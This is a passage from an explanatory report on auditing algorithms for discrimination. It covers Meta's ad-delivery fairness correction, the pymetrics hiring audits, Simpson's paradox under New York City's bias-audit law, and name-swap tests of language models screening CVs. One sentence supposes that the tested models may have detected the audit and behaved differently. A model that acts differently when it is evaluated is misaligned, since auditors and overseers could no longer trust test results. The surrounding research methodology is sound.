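| Housing | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |

Either Meta applies a weaker correction to job and credit ads or it tolerates more skew in them. Outsiders can't tell which, because Meta hasn't published its targets for those categories.

Unlike earlier paired ads, the two copies of each ad could not share an audience, because they would have competed with each other for the same people. The researchers therefore showed them to separate, randomly chosen audiences. Other advertisers may have competed harder for one audience than for the other, which Imana and colleagues acknowledge as a possible confounder. They repeated each comparison on three audiences, and racial variance dropped in all 18 pairs, which differences in competition are unlikely to explain.

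The way they estimated the eligible shares is a bigger concern. They didn't have Meta's data on past showings, so they averaged the delivered shares across all the ads with the correction switched on, which gave 42% Black and 58% white. But numbers tend to lie close to their own average, so the corrected ads would look close to the target even if the target were wrong. The finding needed a baseline that didn't come from the same ads.

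The variance measure also counts the times an ad is shown rather than the people who see it. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero, although it reached 100 times as many men. Lower variance also doesn't mean that either group benefited. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, the corrected ad reached fewer people in both groups.

### Errors in measuring the audience

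Imana and colleagues uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and white voters, but the corrected ads reached audiences that were only 42% Black. This happened because Meta can show an ad only to listed people it can match to an account, and it matched fewer of the Black voters. Without this information, the shortfall of 8 percentage points would look like a skew that Meta's system had failed to remove.

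The researchers found this by uploading each group separately and asking Meta how many accounts it had matched. Meta reports this number as a range, so they used the midpoint. The matched audience was 43% Black and 57% white. It was also 45% male and 55% female, and the corrected ads reached men and women in the same proportions. Almost all the remaining skew therefore arose before Meta delivered any ads.

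Modest differences in match rates are enough to skew an ad's audience. If Meta matches 60% of the white voters on a list of 15,000 white and 15,000 Black voters, it finds 9,000. If it matches 45% of the Black voters, it finds 6,750, which is 43% of the total. An auditor who assumed that the matched audience was evenly split would wrongly attribute this imbalance to the delivery system.

The check also partly solves the problem with the baseline. The matched shares don't depend on which ads the researchers ran, and they agree closely with the averages from the corrected ads. This agreement makes a badly wrong target unlikely, but doesn't prove the target is right, because Meta's own baseline also depends on how many ads each group usually sees.

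Ali and colleagues had instead guarded against uneven matching by comparing two ads aimed at the same audience at the same time. They drew conclusions only when the ads reached groups in different proportions, and never treated a departure from 50% as evidence of skew. A low match rate for one group lowers its share of the people who see each ad, so it can't by itself make the proportions differ between the ads.

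Mistakes about individual people have a different effect. Meta doesn't ask users for their race, so its correction relies on a statistical guess from their surnames and ZIP codes. Suppose the guess is wrong for a share e of the people in each of two groups, whichever ad they see. Then:

measured gap between two ads = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If one ad's audience is 65% Black and another's is 43% Black, the true gap is 22 points. If a fifth of each racial group is misclassified, the measured shares are 59% and 46%, a gap of only 13 points. Imana and colleagues warn that such errors may lead people to underestimate disparities. Under the settlement, this can benefit Meta, because an ad can meet the target on guessed race while missing it on actual race.

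Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied a real campaign in which an American state agency advertised help for small businesses on Google. Google labels some users male or female, partly by drawing inferences from their browsing, and labels the rest unknown. Over 31 weeks in 2024, men received 55.0% of the showings to people with a known gender in the part of the campaign that aimed for as many clicks as possible, and 48.6% in the part that aimed for further activity on the agency's website.

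These percentages leave out everyone in the unknown group, who may differ from the rest. Corpus and Koenecke cite research suggesting that people without labels are more likely to be poor or non-binary. The omission could matter a good deal. If u is the unknown share of the showings, m is the male share among people with labels and q is the male share among people without them, then, treating gender as binary:

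true male share = (1 − u) × m + u × q

Suppose 20% of the showings went to users of unknown gender, and 55% of the rest went to men. The true male share could then be anywhere between 44% and 64%. The skew towards men would disappear if 30% of the unknown users were men, and reverse if the figure were lower. Corpus and Koenecke simulated several possibilities, including an equal split, the same split as among labelled users, and an outside estimate that 58% were men. These are reasonable guesses, but there is no way to tell from the data which is right.

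The researchers also tried to correct the skew by dividing the agency's budget between campaigns for men and women. Google doesn't let advertisers target users of unknown gender separately, so the researchers included them in the men's campaign at some times and in the women's at others. In the click-seeking part of the campaign, the male share of spending fell from 56.3% to 53.2%. The male share of showings barely moved, from 55.0% to 54.7%, and the margin of error for the new figure includes the old one. Leaving out users of unknown gender lowered the male share of showings to 52.2%, but this excluded people the agency wanted to reach. The new campaigns ran for six weeks in early 2025, after the original ones had ended, so changes in Google's system or in competition between advertisers could also have affected the comparison.

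## The pymetrics hiring tests: disparities hidden by pooling

Even with demographic records, an auditor can miss disparities by pooling decisions that should be analyzed separately. The American company pymetrics, which screened job applicants by having them play online games, reported that its software recommended applicants from different racial groups at similar rates. Researchers who later examined the recommendations one position at a time found large racial gaps at about a tenth of the positions they could test.

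### From online games to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games that nobody can win or lose. The software records how each person plays, as a set of numbers meant to capture traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how pymetrics built a model for each job in 2020:

- The employer chose employees who did the job well, usually 50 to 100 of them, and they played the games.
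- A data scientist at pymetrics trained a model to tell these employees apart from a sample of earlier players.
- The data scientist tried the model on a separate set of more than 10,000 earlier players who had given their race and gender, and looked for a version that recommended the groups at similar rates.
- If a version passed, pymetrics used it to score the people who applied for the job.

A high score therefore means that an applicant plays the games like the employer's successful staff. Race can be correlated with the inputs, although it is not one of them. In one client's data, Wilson and colleagues compared each pair of racial groups on each of 64 measurements. They found significant differences in 112 of the 640 comparisons with one statistical test and in 214 with another.

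### The four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through. Its impact ratio compares that rate with the rate of the group that did best:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

The four-fifths rule comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the rule, American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact in hiring (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The guidelines were still in force in June 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring.

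A ratio can fall below 0.8 by chance, so Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, also require the gap to be statistically significant. Let s₁ and n₁ be the selection rate and number of applicants in the most selected group, s₂ and n₂ the same figures for the other group, and p the selection rate for both groups combined. Then:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

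A position shows adverse impact if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

Each condition catches something that the other misses. If a position has 15 applicants from each group and selects 9 and 6 of them, the ratio is 0.67 but z is only 1.1, so the gap could easily be chance. With 10,000 applicants from each group and rates of 60% and 50%, z is 14, but the ratio is 0.83 and the position passes. (The federal rule leaves room for such cases, since a smaller difference may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.)

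### The company's figures and a paid audit

Researchers at pymetrics analysed about 400,000 applicants for 60 jobs and found an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black applicants compared with white applicants. Bommasani and colleagues object that the company published only aggregate results. Its researchers had calculated a ratio for each job before averaging, and these ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios were normally distributed, about one job in ten would have fallen below the passing threshold of 0.8. Some of that spread would be due to chance, but the average of 0.93 is not evidence that every job passed.

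Wilson's team at Northeastern University audited pymetrics from outside in the summer of 2020 and published the audit in 2021. pymetrics paid for it through a research contract with the university. The auditors received all the money before they delivered their findings, and kept the right to publish whatever they found. On the web page *Algorithm Audits*, where the contract and budget are public, Wilson reports also agreeing not to work for a competitor. Four of the published paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the university team alone wrote a separate report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, which also concluded that the company had passed.

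Unlike in a black-box audit, the auditors read the source code and the records of seven completed models, one of which came with its data. pymetrics had picked five of the seven at random from recent work, and included another because the client had asked for extensive changes to the fairness test. The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use race or gender to train the models. The auditors also tried to get a biased model past the test by supplying rigged employee data, but failed. They found that the software did not stop a data scientist from releasing an untested model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer.

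The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or to test combinations of race and gender. They also didn't examine how the models had treated real applicants. The company's fairness test used earlier players, who may differ from the people who apply for a given job. Suppose a model recommends fast players. If half of the earlier players in each group are fast, the impact ratio is 1. If 60% of the white applicants for a particular job are fast but only 45% of the Black applicants are, the same model has a ratio of 0.75. Wilson and colleagues raised this concern. pymetrics said it checked its models again after they had scored real applicants. The auditors considered this a reasonable safeguard but did not audit it.

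### Results for each position

Bommasani and colleagues obtained the company's records for December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that gave the company no veto over the research. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The software recommended about 58% of applicants for the average position. The researchers treat the rest as rejected, because the average position received about 2,400 applications and recruiters could hardly have read them all.

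Pooled across all positions, the selection rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Every other racial group also passed. The researchers then tested each position separately, wherever at least 30 applicants had given their race:

| | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
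| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction is necessary because, even if Black applicants had the same true chance as a comparison group at all 772 positions, about 19 positions would show a significant gap to their disadvantage by luck. The actual number would be somewhat higher, because the test always uses whichever group did best as the comparison. So 136 is too many for chance alone to explain, but some of those gaps are probably due to chance.

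Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the 772 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/772, the second with 2 × 0.05/772, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value below its limit and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5%, or about four positions out of 82. The uncorrected count is still useful because an agency investigating one employer for its own reasons may be running only one test, and need not correct for the other 771.

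The 82 positions were popular. They received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, 26% of all applications Black applicants submitted, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, mistakenly gives the 26% as a share of applicants. The researchers also tested combinations of race and gender, which the earlier auditors had agreed to leave out, and found that 51% of Black women had applied to at least one position with adverse impact on Black women.

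### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose two groups, A and B, apply for two positions. Position X has a selection rate of 80% for group A and 60% for group B. Position Y has a selection rate of 20% for both groups.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio of B's rate to A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position X | 320 of 400 (80%) | 420 of 700 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Position Y | 120 of 600 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 1.00 |
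| Both | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 1.09 |

Position X fails the four-fifths rule, with a z of 6.8, yet in the pooled figures group B does better. The reason is that a pooled rate depends on where people apply as well as on how each position treats them:

pooled rate = sum over positions of (share of the group's applications × selection rate there)

The overall selection rate is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% for group A and 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% for group B. Most of group B applied for the easier position, which more than offset its lower selection rate there. If position Y had selected 22% of group A and 18% of group B, group A would have had the higher rate at both positions but the lower rate overall (45% against 47%). Statisticians call such a complete reversal Simpson's paradox.

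Pooling can also produce a false alarm. With the same applicants, suppose the selection rate is 80% for both groups in position X and 20% for both in position Y. The groups have equal rates within each position, but the pooled rates are 44% for group A and 62% for group B, a ratio of 0.71.

One remedy is to recalculate group B's rate as if its members had applied to the two positions in group A's proportions. In the original example this gives 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 20 = 36%, compared with 44% for group A. The direction of the gap is now right, but the ratio is 0.82, which passes, and no single figure for both positions can show that one of them fails.

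Pooling the pymetrics results probably hid the severe gaps at some positions by combining them with moderate gaps at most others. Differences in where people applied may also have contributed. Stanford HAI illustrates pooling with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Such cancellation is probably not the main explanation for the pymetrics result, because there is little sign of a field where the software favoured Black applicants. They had a lower impact ratio than white applicants in every occupational category that Bommasani and colleagues report.

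### Missing answers about race

Race is missing for 60% of the applicants. After the games, pymetrics offered applicants an optional survey that asked their race, but each employer decided whether to allow it. The company had told Wilson and colleagues that more than 75% of players completed the survey. If that is right, many of the applicants whose race is missing must have applied to employers that didn't allow the survey, and no one knows what racial disparities those employers' positions would have shown.

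Where the survey did run, counting the people who skipped it could change a position's result. Suppose 400 Black and 400 white applicants give their race, and the software recommends 50% of the Black applicants and 65% of the white applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.77. Suppose another 600 from each group don't answer, and the software recommends 56% of those Black applicants and 62% of those white applicants. The combined rates are 53.6% and 63.2%, and the ratio is 0.85. Different assumptions would make the gap wider. pymetrics had compared its survey with four clients' own records and found that people in different groups were similarly willing to answer. That is somewhat reassuring, though the finding came from the company itself.

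Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate adverse impact, because they couldn't count applicants of unknown race or test positions where too few people had answered. They are right about the number of people affected, which can only grow as more positions are tested. But the 10.6% isn't necessarily an understatement, because it is a share of the 772 positions tested, out of 1,746, and the share among the other 974 could be higher or lower. There may also be adverse impact in some of the remaining 690 tested positions, which may have had too few applicants for a large gap to reach significance.

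### Adverse impact without a cause

The results show that outcomes differ at particular positions, but not why. The employer may have chosen an unrepresentative set of successful staff for the model to imitate. The games may measure something that differs between groups, which may or may not matter for the job. Or a position may have attracted Black and white applicants who differed in other ways. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how suitable the applicants were. They point out that adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

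Country is one possible confounder. The survey used American racial categories, but the most common city in the data is London, and only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country (more than half gave none). If a position's Asian applicants mostly live in one country and its white applicants in another, a gap between them could reflect language or schooling. Device type is another possible confounder, because people play some games differently on a phone than on a computer. Although pymetrics adjusted its data for this, an imperfect adjustment would affect any group that relies more on phones.

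The Stanford HAI summary says that hiring tools "increase racial bias", but the study does not show an increase. To show one, the researchers would have to compare the software's recommendations with the choices the same employers would have made without it, which the study did not do.

### Running the stored models again

A stored model always gives the same score for the same gameplay record, so pymetrics could work out how its models would have scored applicants for jobs they never applied for. At the researchers' request, it ran its models on the records of a random sample of applicants, which produced results for 939 people from 495 models.

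The researchers used the rerun to study people whom the software rejected everywhere. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% had received no recommendation. They might have chosen unsuitable jobs, but the researchers couldn't tell from the records of real applications. In the rerun, at least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people, so the jobs a person chose did make a difference.

Choice of job was only part of the explanation. The researchers also simulated people who applied to a random selection of the models that had scored applicants with similar interests. These people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by every model below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been unrelated, so the models tend to reject the same people.

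Employers may reject the same applicants even if a shared vendor isn't the cause. Suppose half of all applicants appeal to 80% of employers and the other half to 20%, and each employer decides independently. Based on the average selection rate of 50%, we would expect about 6% of people who apply to four employers to be rejected by all of them. But 21% would be, because the same people are unappealing to most employers. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, and suggest that the excess may be distinctive of centralised screening. But the experiment's designers had made the applications about equally appealing, which removes the differences that would lead separate employers to agree.

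A rerun could also help explain the racial gaps. If every model scored the same large group of Black and white applicants, differences in who applied to each position would no longer affect the comparison. A model that still had an impact ratio of 0.75 would be producing the gap itself, at least for that group of people. The sample of 939 was too small for this, because fewer than 4% of all applicants said they were Black, so it probably included only about 34 people known to be Black. An easier check would use the 42 models that served more than one employer. If one model's impact ratio varied widely between employers, by more than chance would explain, the applicants would be a likelier cause than the model.

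### Pooling under New York City's law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an annual independent "bias audit" of automated hiring tools, including a test for disparate impact. Employers must publish a summary with selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Enforcement began in July 2023.

The worked example in *The Rules of the City of New York* has a vendor hand over data "from multiple employers", which the auditor merges into one table. It contains 797 white applicants and 390 Black applicants, with an impact ratio of 0.84 for the Black applicants. The employers' separate results aren't given, but these invented ones would add up to the same totals:

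| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 240 of 400 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Second employer | 172 of 397 (43%) | 80 of 190 (42%) | 0.97 |
| The city's merged table | 412 of 797 (52%) | 170 of 390 (44%) | 0.84 |

The first employer's gap is statistically significant and fails the four-fifths rule, yet it could publish the merged figure of 0.84.

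The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers who use the same tool may pool their data, even if they used it for different types of positions. An employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. In the second case, the audit might include none of its applicants. If all of pymetrics's models counted as one tool, the published ratio for Black applicants in the records that Bommasani and colleagues analysed would be 0.90, and readers would not learn about the 82 positions.

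The city's treatment of missing data has a similar weakness. Auditors aren't allowed to infer anyone's race, which avoids the kind of errors that affect Meta's guesses from surnames and ZIP codes. But they only have to report how many people are in an unknown category, so an audit could leave out 60% of applicants, as the pymetrics data would require, and still comply. The guidance doesn't set a test for statistical significance, and the law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

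Pooling can legitimately help a small employer that has too few applicants for a meaningful test, and the city lets such an employer add other employers' data to its own. This improves statistical validity, but the result then estimates the tool's average effect across employers rather than its effect on the people applying for one job. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position. The city's requirements are a minimum, so auditors can already publish each position's impact ratio beside the pooled one, along with the number of applicants of unknown race for that position.

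## Swapped names in AI résumé screening

The researchers who studied pymetrics couldn't rule out that Black and white applicants for a position differed in ways missing from the records. A correspondence test avoids this problem because auditors write the applications themselves. In their study of employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly gave CVs either white-sounding names, such as Emily and Greg, or Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha and Jamal. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the study's callback rate at about 6.5% for the Black-sounding names and 3.2 percentage points higher for the white-sounding ones. That gap was as large as the benefit of eight extra years of experience, according to *Testing discrimination in practice*.

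Many researchers have since run the same test on language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which employers now use to rate CVs. Some have found bias against Black applicants, some have found bias in their favour, and some have found none. The findings differ even though the test ought to work even better on models, because researchers can submit the same CV twice under different names, which an employer would notice.

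### What a name tells an employer

Employers can infer social background as well as race from a name. In a 2017 survey experiment, the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis asked people which race they associated with various first names. They were less likely to recognise Jalen and Nia as Black names than DaShawn and Tanisha. Black mothers who choose Jalen or Nia tend to be more educated than those who choose DaShawn or Tanisha. A researcher who picks the names that people most readily recognise as Black may therefore also pick names that suggest a poorer background.

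Names go in and out of fashion, so they also hint at age. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to generate test names that were common among people born between 1970 and 2000.

Assigning names at random shows that the name caused the gap in callbacks, but an employer who rejects Lakisha may be reacting to her race, her presumed class or an unfamiliar name. Bertrand and Mullainathan presented evidence against class and familiarity as explanations, but the debate has continued. Some employers may not have noticed the names, in which case the study understates the effect on those who did. To separate race from class, an auditor can use names from several social backgrounds within each racial group and check whether the racial gap persists among names that suggest the same background.

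### Groups with the same average and a different spread

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out another weakness in 1993. An employer learns only part of what matters from a CV, and may believe that the rest varies more in one group than in the other.

Suppose a job requires an ability of 70. Employers believe that people with a certain CV have an average ability of 60 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10 in group A and 8 in group B. The table gives the chance that an applicant meets the requirement, for this CV and for a stronger one.

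| Average ability suggested by the CV | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 15.9% | 10.6% |
| 80 | 84.1% | 89.4% |

If employers call people back in proportion to these chances, group A gets 50% more callbacks with the weaker CV, the same ratio that Bertrand and Mullainathan found. With the stronger CV, group B gets more. Employers who act on such beliefs still treat people differently because of their group, so this isn't a defence against a charge of disparate treatment. But the auditor can't conclude that employers think less of group B on average or hold it to a higher standard. Even the direction of the gap depends on how good the auditor's CV is.

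David Neumark, another economist, proposed a correction in 2012 that uses CVs of different quality. Let q be the ability the CV suggests, c the requirement, d any penalty for belonging to the group and s the spread within the group. Then:

chance of a callback = Φ[(q − d − c) / s]

Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below the value in brackets. For group A, improving the CV from 60 to 80 moves that value from −1 to 1, or 0.1 per point of quality. For group B it moves from −1.25 to 1.25, or 0.125 per point. Dividing 0.1 by 0.125 gives 0.8, so group B's spread must be 0.8 times group A's. Multiplying group B's −1.25 by 0.8 gives −1, the same as group A's value, so the penalty d is zero.

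The correction assumes that the same improvement in a résumé counts equally for both groups. It fails if employers give a Black applicant less credit for the same degree. When Neumark applied the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, the evidence of discrimination against Black applicants remained.

If a language model gives each CV a score, the auditor can compare the averages and spreads directly. Heckman and Siegelman's problem arises when the model answers only yes or no, as it does in several of the studies below, or when an employer rejects everyone below a set score.

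### Six studies of CV screening

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. They added names to CVs and checked which CVs came out closest to a job description. CVs with white names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests. That percentage appears to be a share of only 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations. It measures how often white names came out ahead, not by how much. All three models are also derived from Mistral-7B.

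In the same year, Johann Gaebler and colleagues had language models assess applicants for teaching jobs and found moderate gaps in favour of women and minorities. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found larger gaps in the same direction, but only with some prompts (the instructions and background given to the model). Gao and colleagues compared 14 models from different years, and David Rozado (2026) made models choose between a man and a woman. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked the same models for several kinds of answer. The table leaves out the study by Gaebler and colleagues.

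| | Models | CVs and names | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | 554 CVs, 571 job descriptions, 120 first names | Find the CVs most similar to a job description | White names favoured in 85.1% of tests, women's names in 11.1% |
| Karvonen and Marks | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models | 111 CVs from information technology | Interview, yes or no | Gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants |
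| Gao and colleagues | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | 24,024 pairs of invented profiles, 6,006 job postings | Callback, yes or no | From 2.1 points in favour of white names to 3.0 in favour of Black names |
| Rozado | 22 | Pairs of CVs for 70 professions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's | Choose one of the two | Every model chose women more often |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 profiles, 40 names | Rate from 1 to 5, shortlist yes or no, or rank four | No gap remained significant after correction for multiple tests |

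These studies differ in several ways, so comparing their results doesn't show which difference matters. Better evidence comes from researchers who changed only one thing.

### Model versions

Gao and colleagues gave every model the same instructions, to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no". GPT-3.5, released in 2023, gave different answers to the two names in 1,396 pairs. It answered "yes" to only the white name in 953 pairs and to only the Black name in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. Random variation would have split the 1,396 about evenly. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

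The comparison is good evidence that the direction of the gap depends on the model. It is weaker evidence of a general change between generations, because only one of the 14 models dates from before 2024. Size may matter too. Among Meta's models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.0 points, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B had no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to make models behave well reversed the bias, but they didn't test this.

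An audit's result can also depend on what the auditor asks the model to do. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women for callbacks by 2.1 points. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five older models, one of them also from DeepSeek, to estimate each applicant's salary. All five gave higher estimates for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%. A model might plausibly favour women for interviews and still estimate lower salaries for them, since women do earn less on average. But the two teams also used different CVs and gender cues, so the difference in what they asked for may not be the reason their results disagree.

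### One CV at a time or two side by side

The models Rozado tested consistently preferred women when choosing between two CVs, but when they rated each CV separately, the difference in scores was negligible. The same model can produce both results. Suppose a model rates CVs from 0 to 100 and gives a woman 0.1 points more than a man with the same CV. That difference would seem negligible in the average ratings, but if the model had to choose between the two candidates, it could pick the woman every time.

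Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether switching from rating to ranking can reverse the direction of bias. The sociologist Martin Lukk had reported that models allocating charitable aid favoured minority applicants when rating them separately but penalised some of them when ranking them. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring. In ratings from 1 to 5, Black names scored 0.047 points higher, with a margin of error that only just excluded zero before correction. In rankings of four candidates they detected no gap, and after adding more data they could rule out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places.

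But they allowed the models to give candidates equal ranks, and the models always did so when the applications differed only in the names. The rankings they analysed therefore used applications of varying quality. The result doesn't contradict Rozado's, because his models had to choose one candidate. A forced choice also doesn't always push the result in the same direction. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compares ten bias tests on ten models. Two of the tests forced a choice on age, and one showed a preference for younger candidates while the other leaned towards older ones.

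The order in which candidates are listed also affects the results. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places. Most of the models Rozado tested also tended to choose the first CV. Suppose a model picks the first of two equal CVs 60% of the time, whatever the names. An auditor who always lists the white applicant first will find that the model chooses white applicants 60% of the time and Black applicants 40%. If the order is random, the effect cancels out on average and only adds noise.

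### Bare and realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks started with short prompts like those in earlier studies, each with an instruction not to discriminate. The racial gaps were close to zero. They then added a real company's name, location and culture, taken from its careers page. Details about Meta led GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash to favour Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points, and increased the gap for Mistral Small, an open model, from 2 to 11 points.

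The gaps remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks removed the company's language about diversity, which had seemed a likely cause. Having the models reason step by step before answering removed the bias, and telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. For Claude, this last comparison also involved a change of model, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the stricter rule and the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.

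Part of the change could come from how many applicants the model accepts. As with strict and lenient mortgage lenders, the same small preference produces a wider gap when more applicants are close to the cut-off, which is likeliest when the model accepts about half of them. Researchers can check for this by reporting acceptance rates for each prompt. (Vohra and Ravikiran's models shortlisted 56% of applicants, so even a small preference should have shown up in their yes-or-no results, where the gap was only 0.2 points.)

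Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models with bare prompts, while Karvonen and Marks tested older models with realistic ones. The newer models would have to be tested with those realistic prompts to find out whether the gaps have disappeared or the newer study simply didn't provoke them. The newer models may also have detected that they were being tested, which is a risk in any audit of a system that can behave differently when tested.

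Small changes of wording seem to matter less, at least for these newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases of their rating instructions, and one at first seemed to produce a gap of 0.32 points against Black names. The gap arose because they had mistakenly put the Black names in that part of the study on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications with white names. When they compared the names on the same applications, the effect of wording disappeared. Swapping names protects against confounders only if every group's names go on the same CVs.

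### Which names and what else is on the CV

Wilson and Caliskan found that the choice of names could reverse their result. Some names appear far more often than others in the text a language model learns from. In their main test, the white names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's names, to reflect the American population. When they matched names for frequency in a different way, the models favoured the other racial group in most tests. Shorter CVs also led to more biased results, perhaps because the name then makes up more of the text.

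Auditors can also signal a group by stating an applicant's race or listing a club. Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether different cues for the same group have the same effect. Across 14.8 million prompts, the cues changed the models' responses in ways that overlapped only partly, so the size and direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue, according to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026).

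Combining cues makes an application more realistic but the result harder to interpret. In Keita and colleagues' main test, the male and female versions of a CV differed in name, title and pronouns, and in descriptions such as "technical lead" for the man and "people manager" for the woman. An employer could reasonably pay those two people differently, so the researchers separated the cues on 300 CVs. Male names, titles and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models when the model played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it played a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

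Having a name on a CV can affect its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares CVs with and without names and reports that some models scored the named versions lower, whatever race or gender the name suggested, while others scored them higher. An auditor who compared CVs with Black-sounding names only to nameless CVs could mistake the effect of having a name for racial bias.

### The same CV, scored again

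If a screening tool gives different scores to identical CVs, a changed score after a name swap is little evidence that the name caused the change. In January and February 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The group's *Humanless Resources?* reports that both gave different scores to identical CVs. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that two staff members each submitted the same CV to ten identical job listings and then ten times to a single listing. On Talenteria, the researchers set the software to reject applicants who scored below 6 out of 10 and interview those who scored between 6 and 9. The scores varied enough to change whether the same person was interviewed or rejected.

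The test used CVs from only two people, so it can't show how often this happens to applicants in general. It also didn't test for discrimination, since nobody changed the names. But it shows how an auditor could mistake inconsistent scoring for racial bias. The same CV might score 7 under the name Emily and 5 under the name Lakisha, even if the name had no effect on either score.

Ul Haq and colleagues measured this kind of variation in two recent models. They had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 unchanged CVs seven times and recorded the top five for each job. On average, a single run left out 29.6% of GPT-6 Luna's usual top five and 18.3% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. They then added a name or a demographic label to one CV at a time. This removed 25% to 50% of GPT-6 Luna's top candidates from the shortlist and 4% to 15% of GPT-6.1 Sol's, depending on the group. They concluded that changing the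 demographic details affects a shortlist about as much as running the model again, or less.

The two sets of figures aren't quite comparable. In the reruns, the model scored every CV again, so a candidate could lose a place because somebody else's score went up. In the demographic test, it rescored only the altered CV, which left less room for random changes. That could explain why GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlists appeared more stable when the researchers altered the CVs than when they didn't. However, the demographic test used single scores, which made random changes more likely than in the reruns, where each run was compared with an average of seven. A proper noise control would rescore one unchanged CV and keep the other scores fixed.

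Software can be consistent without being fair or accurate. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested Laya, a model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. It gave the same CV the same score every time, but adding one line to a CV removed 12% to 24% of the top candidates. Its scores were also hardly better than chance at identifying suitable applicants.

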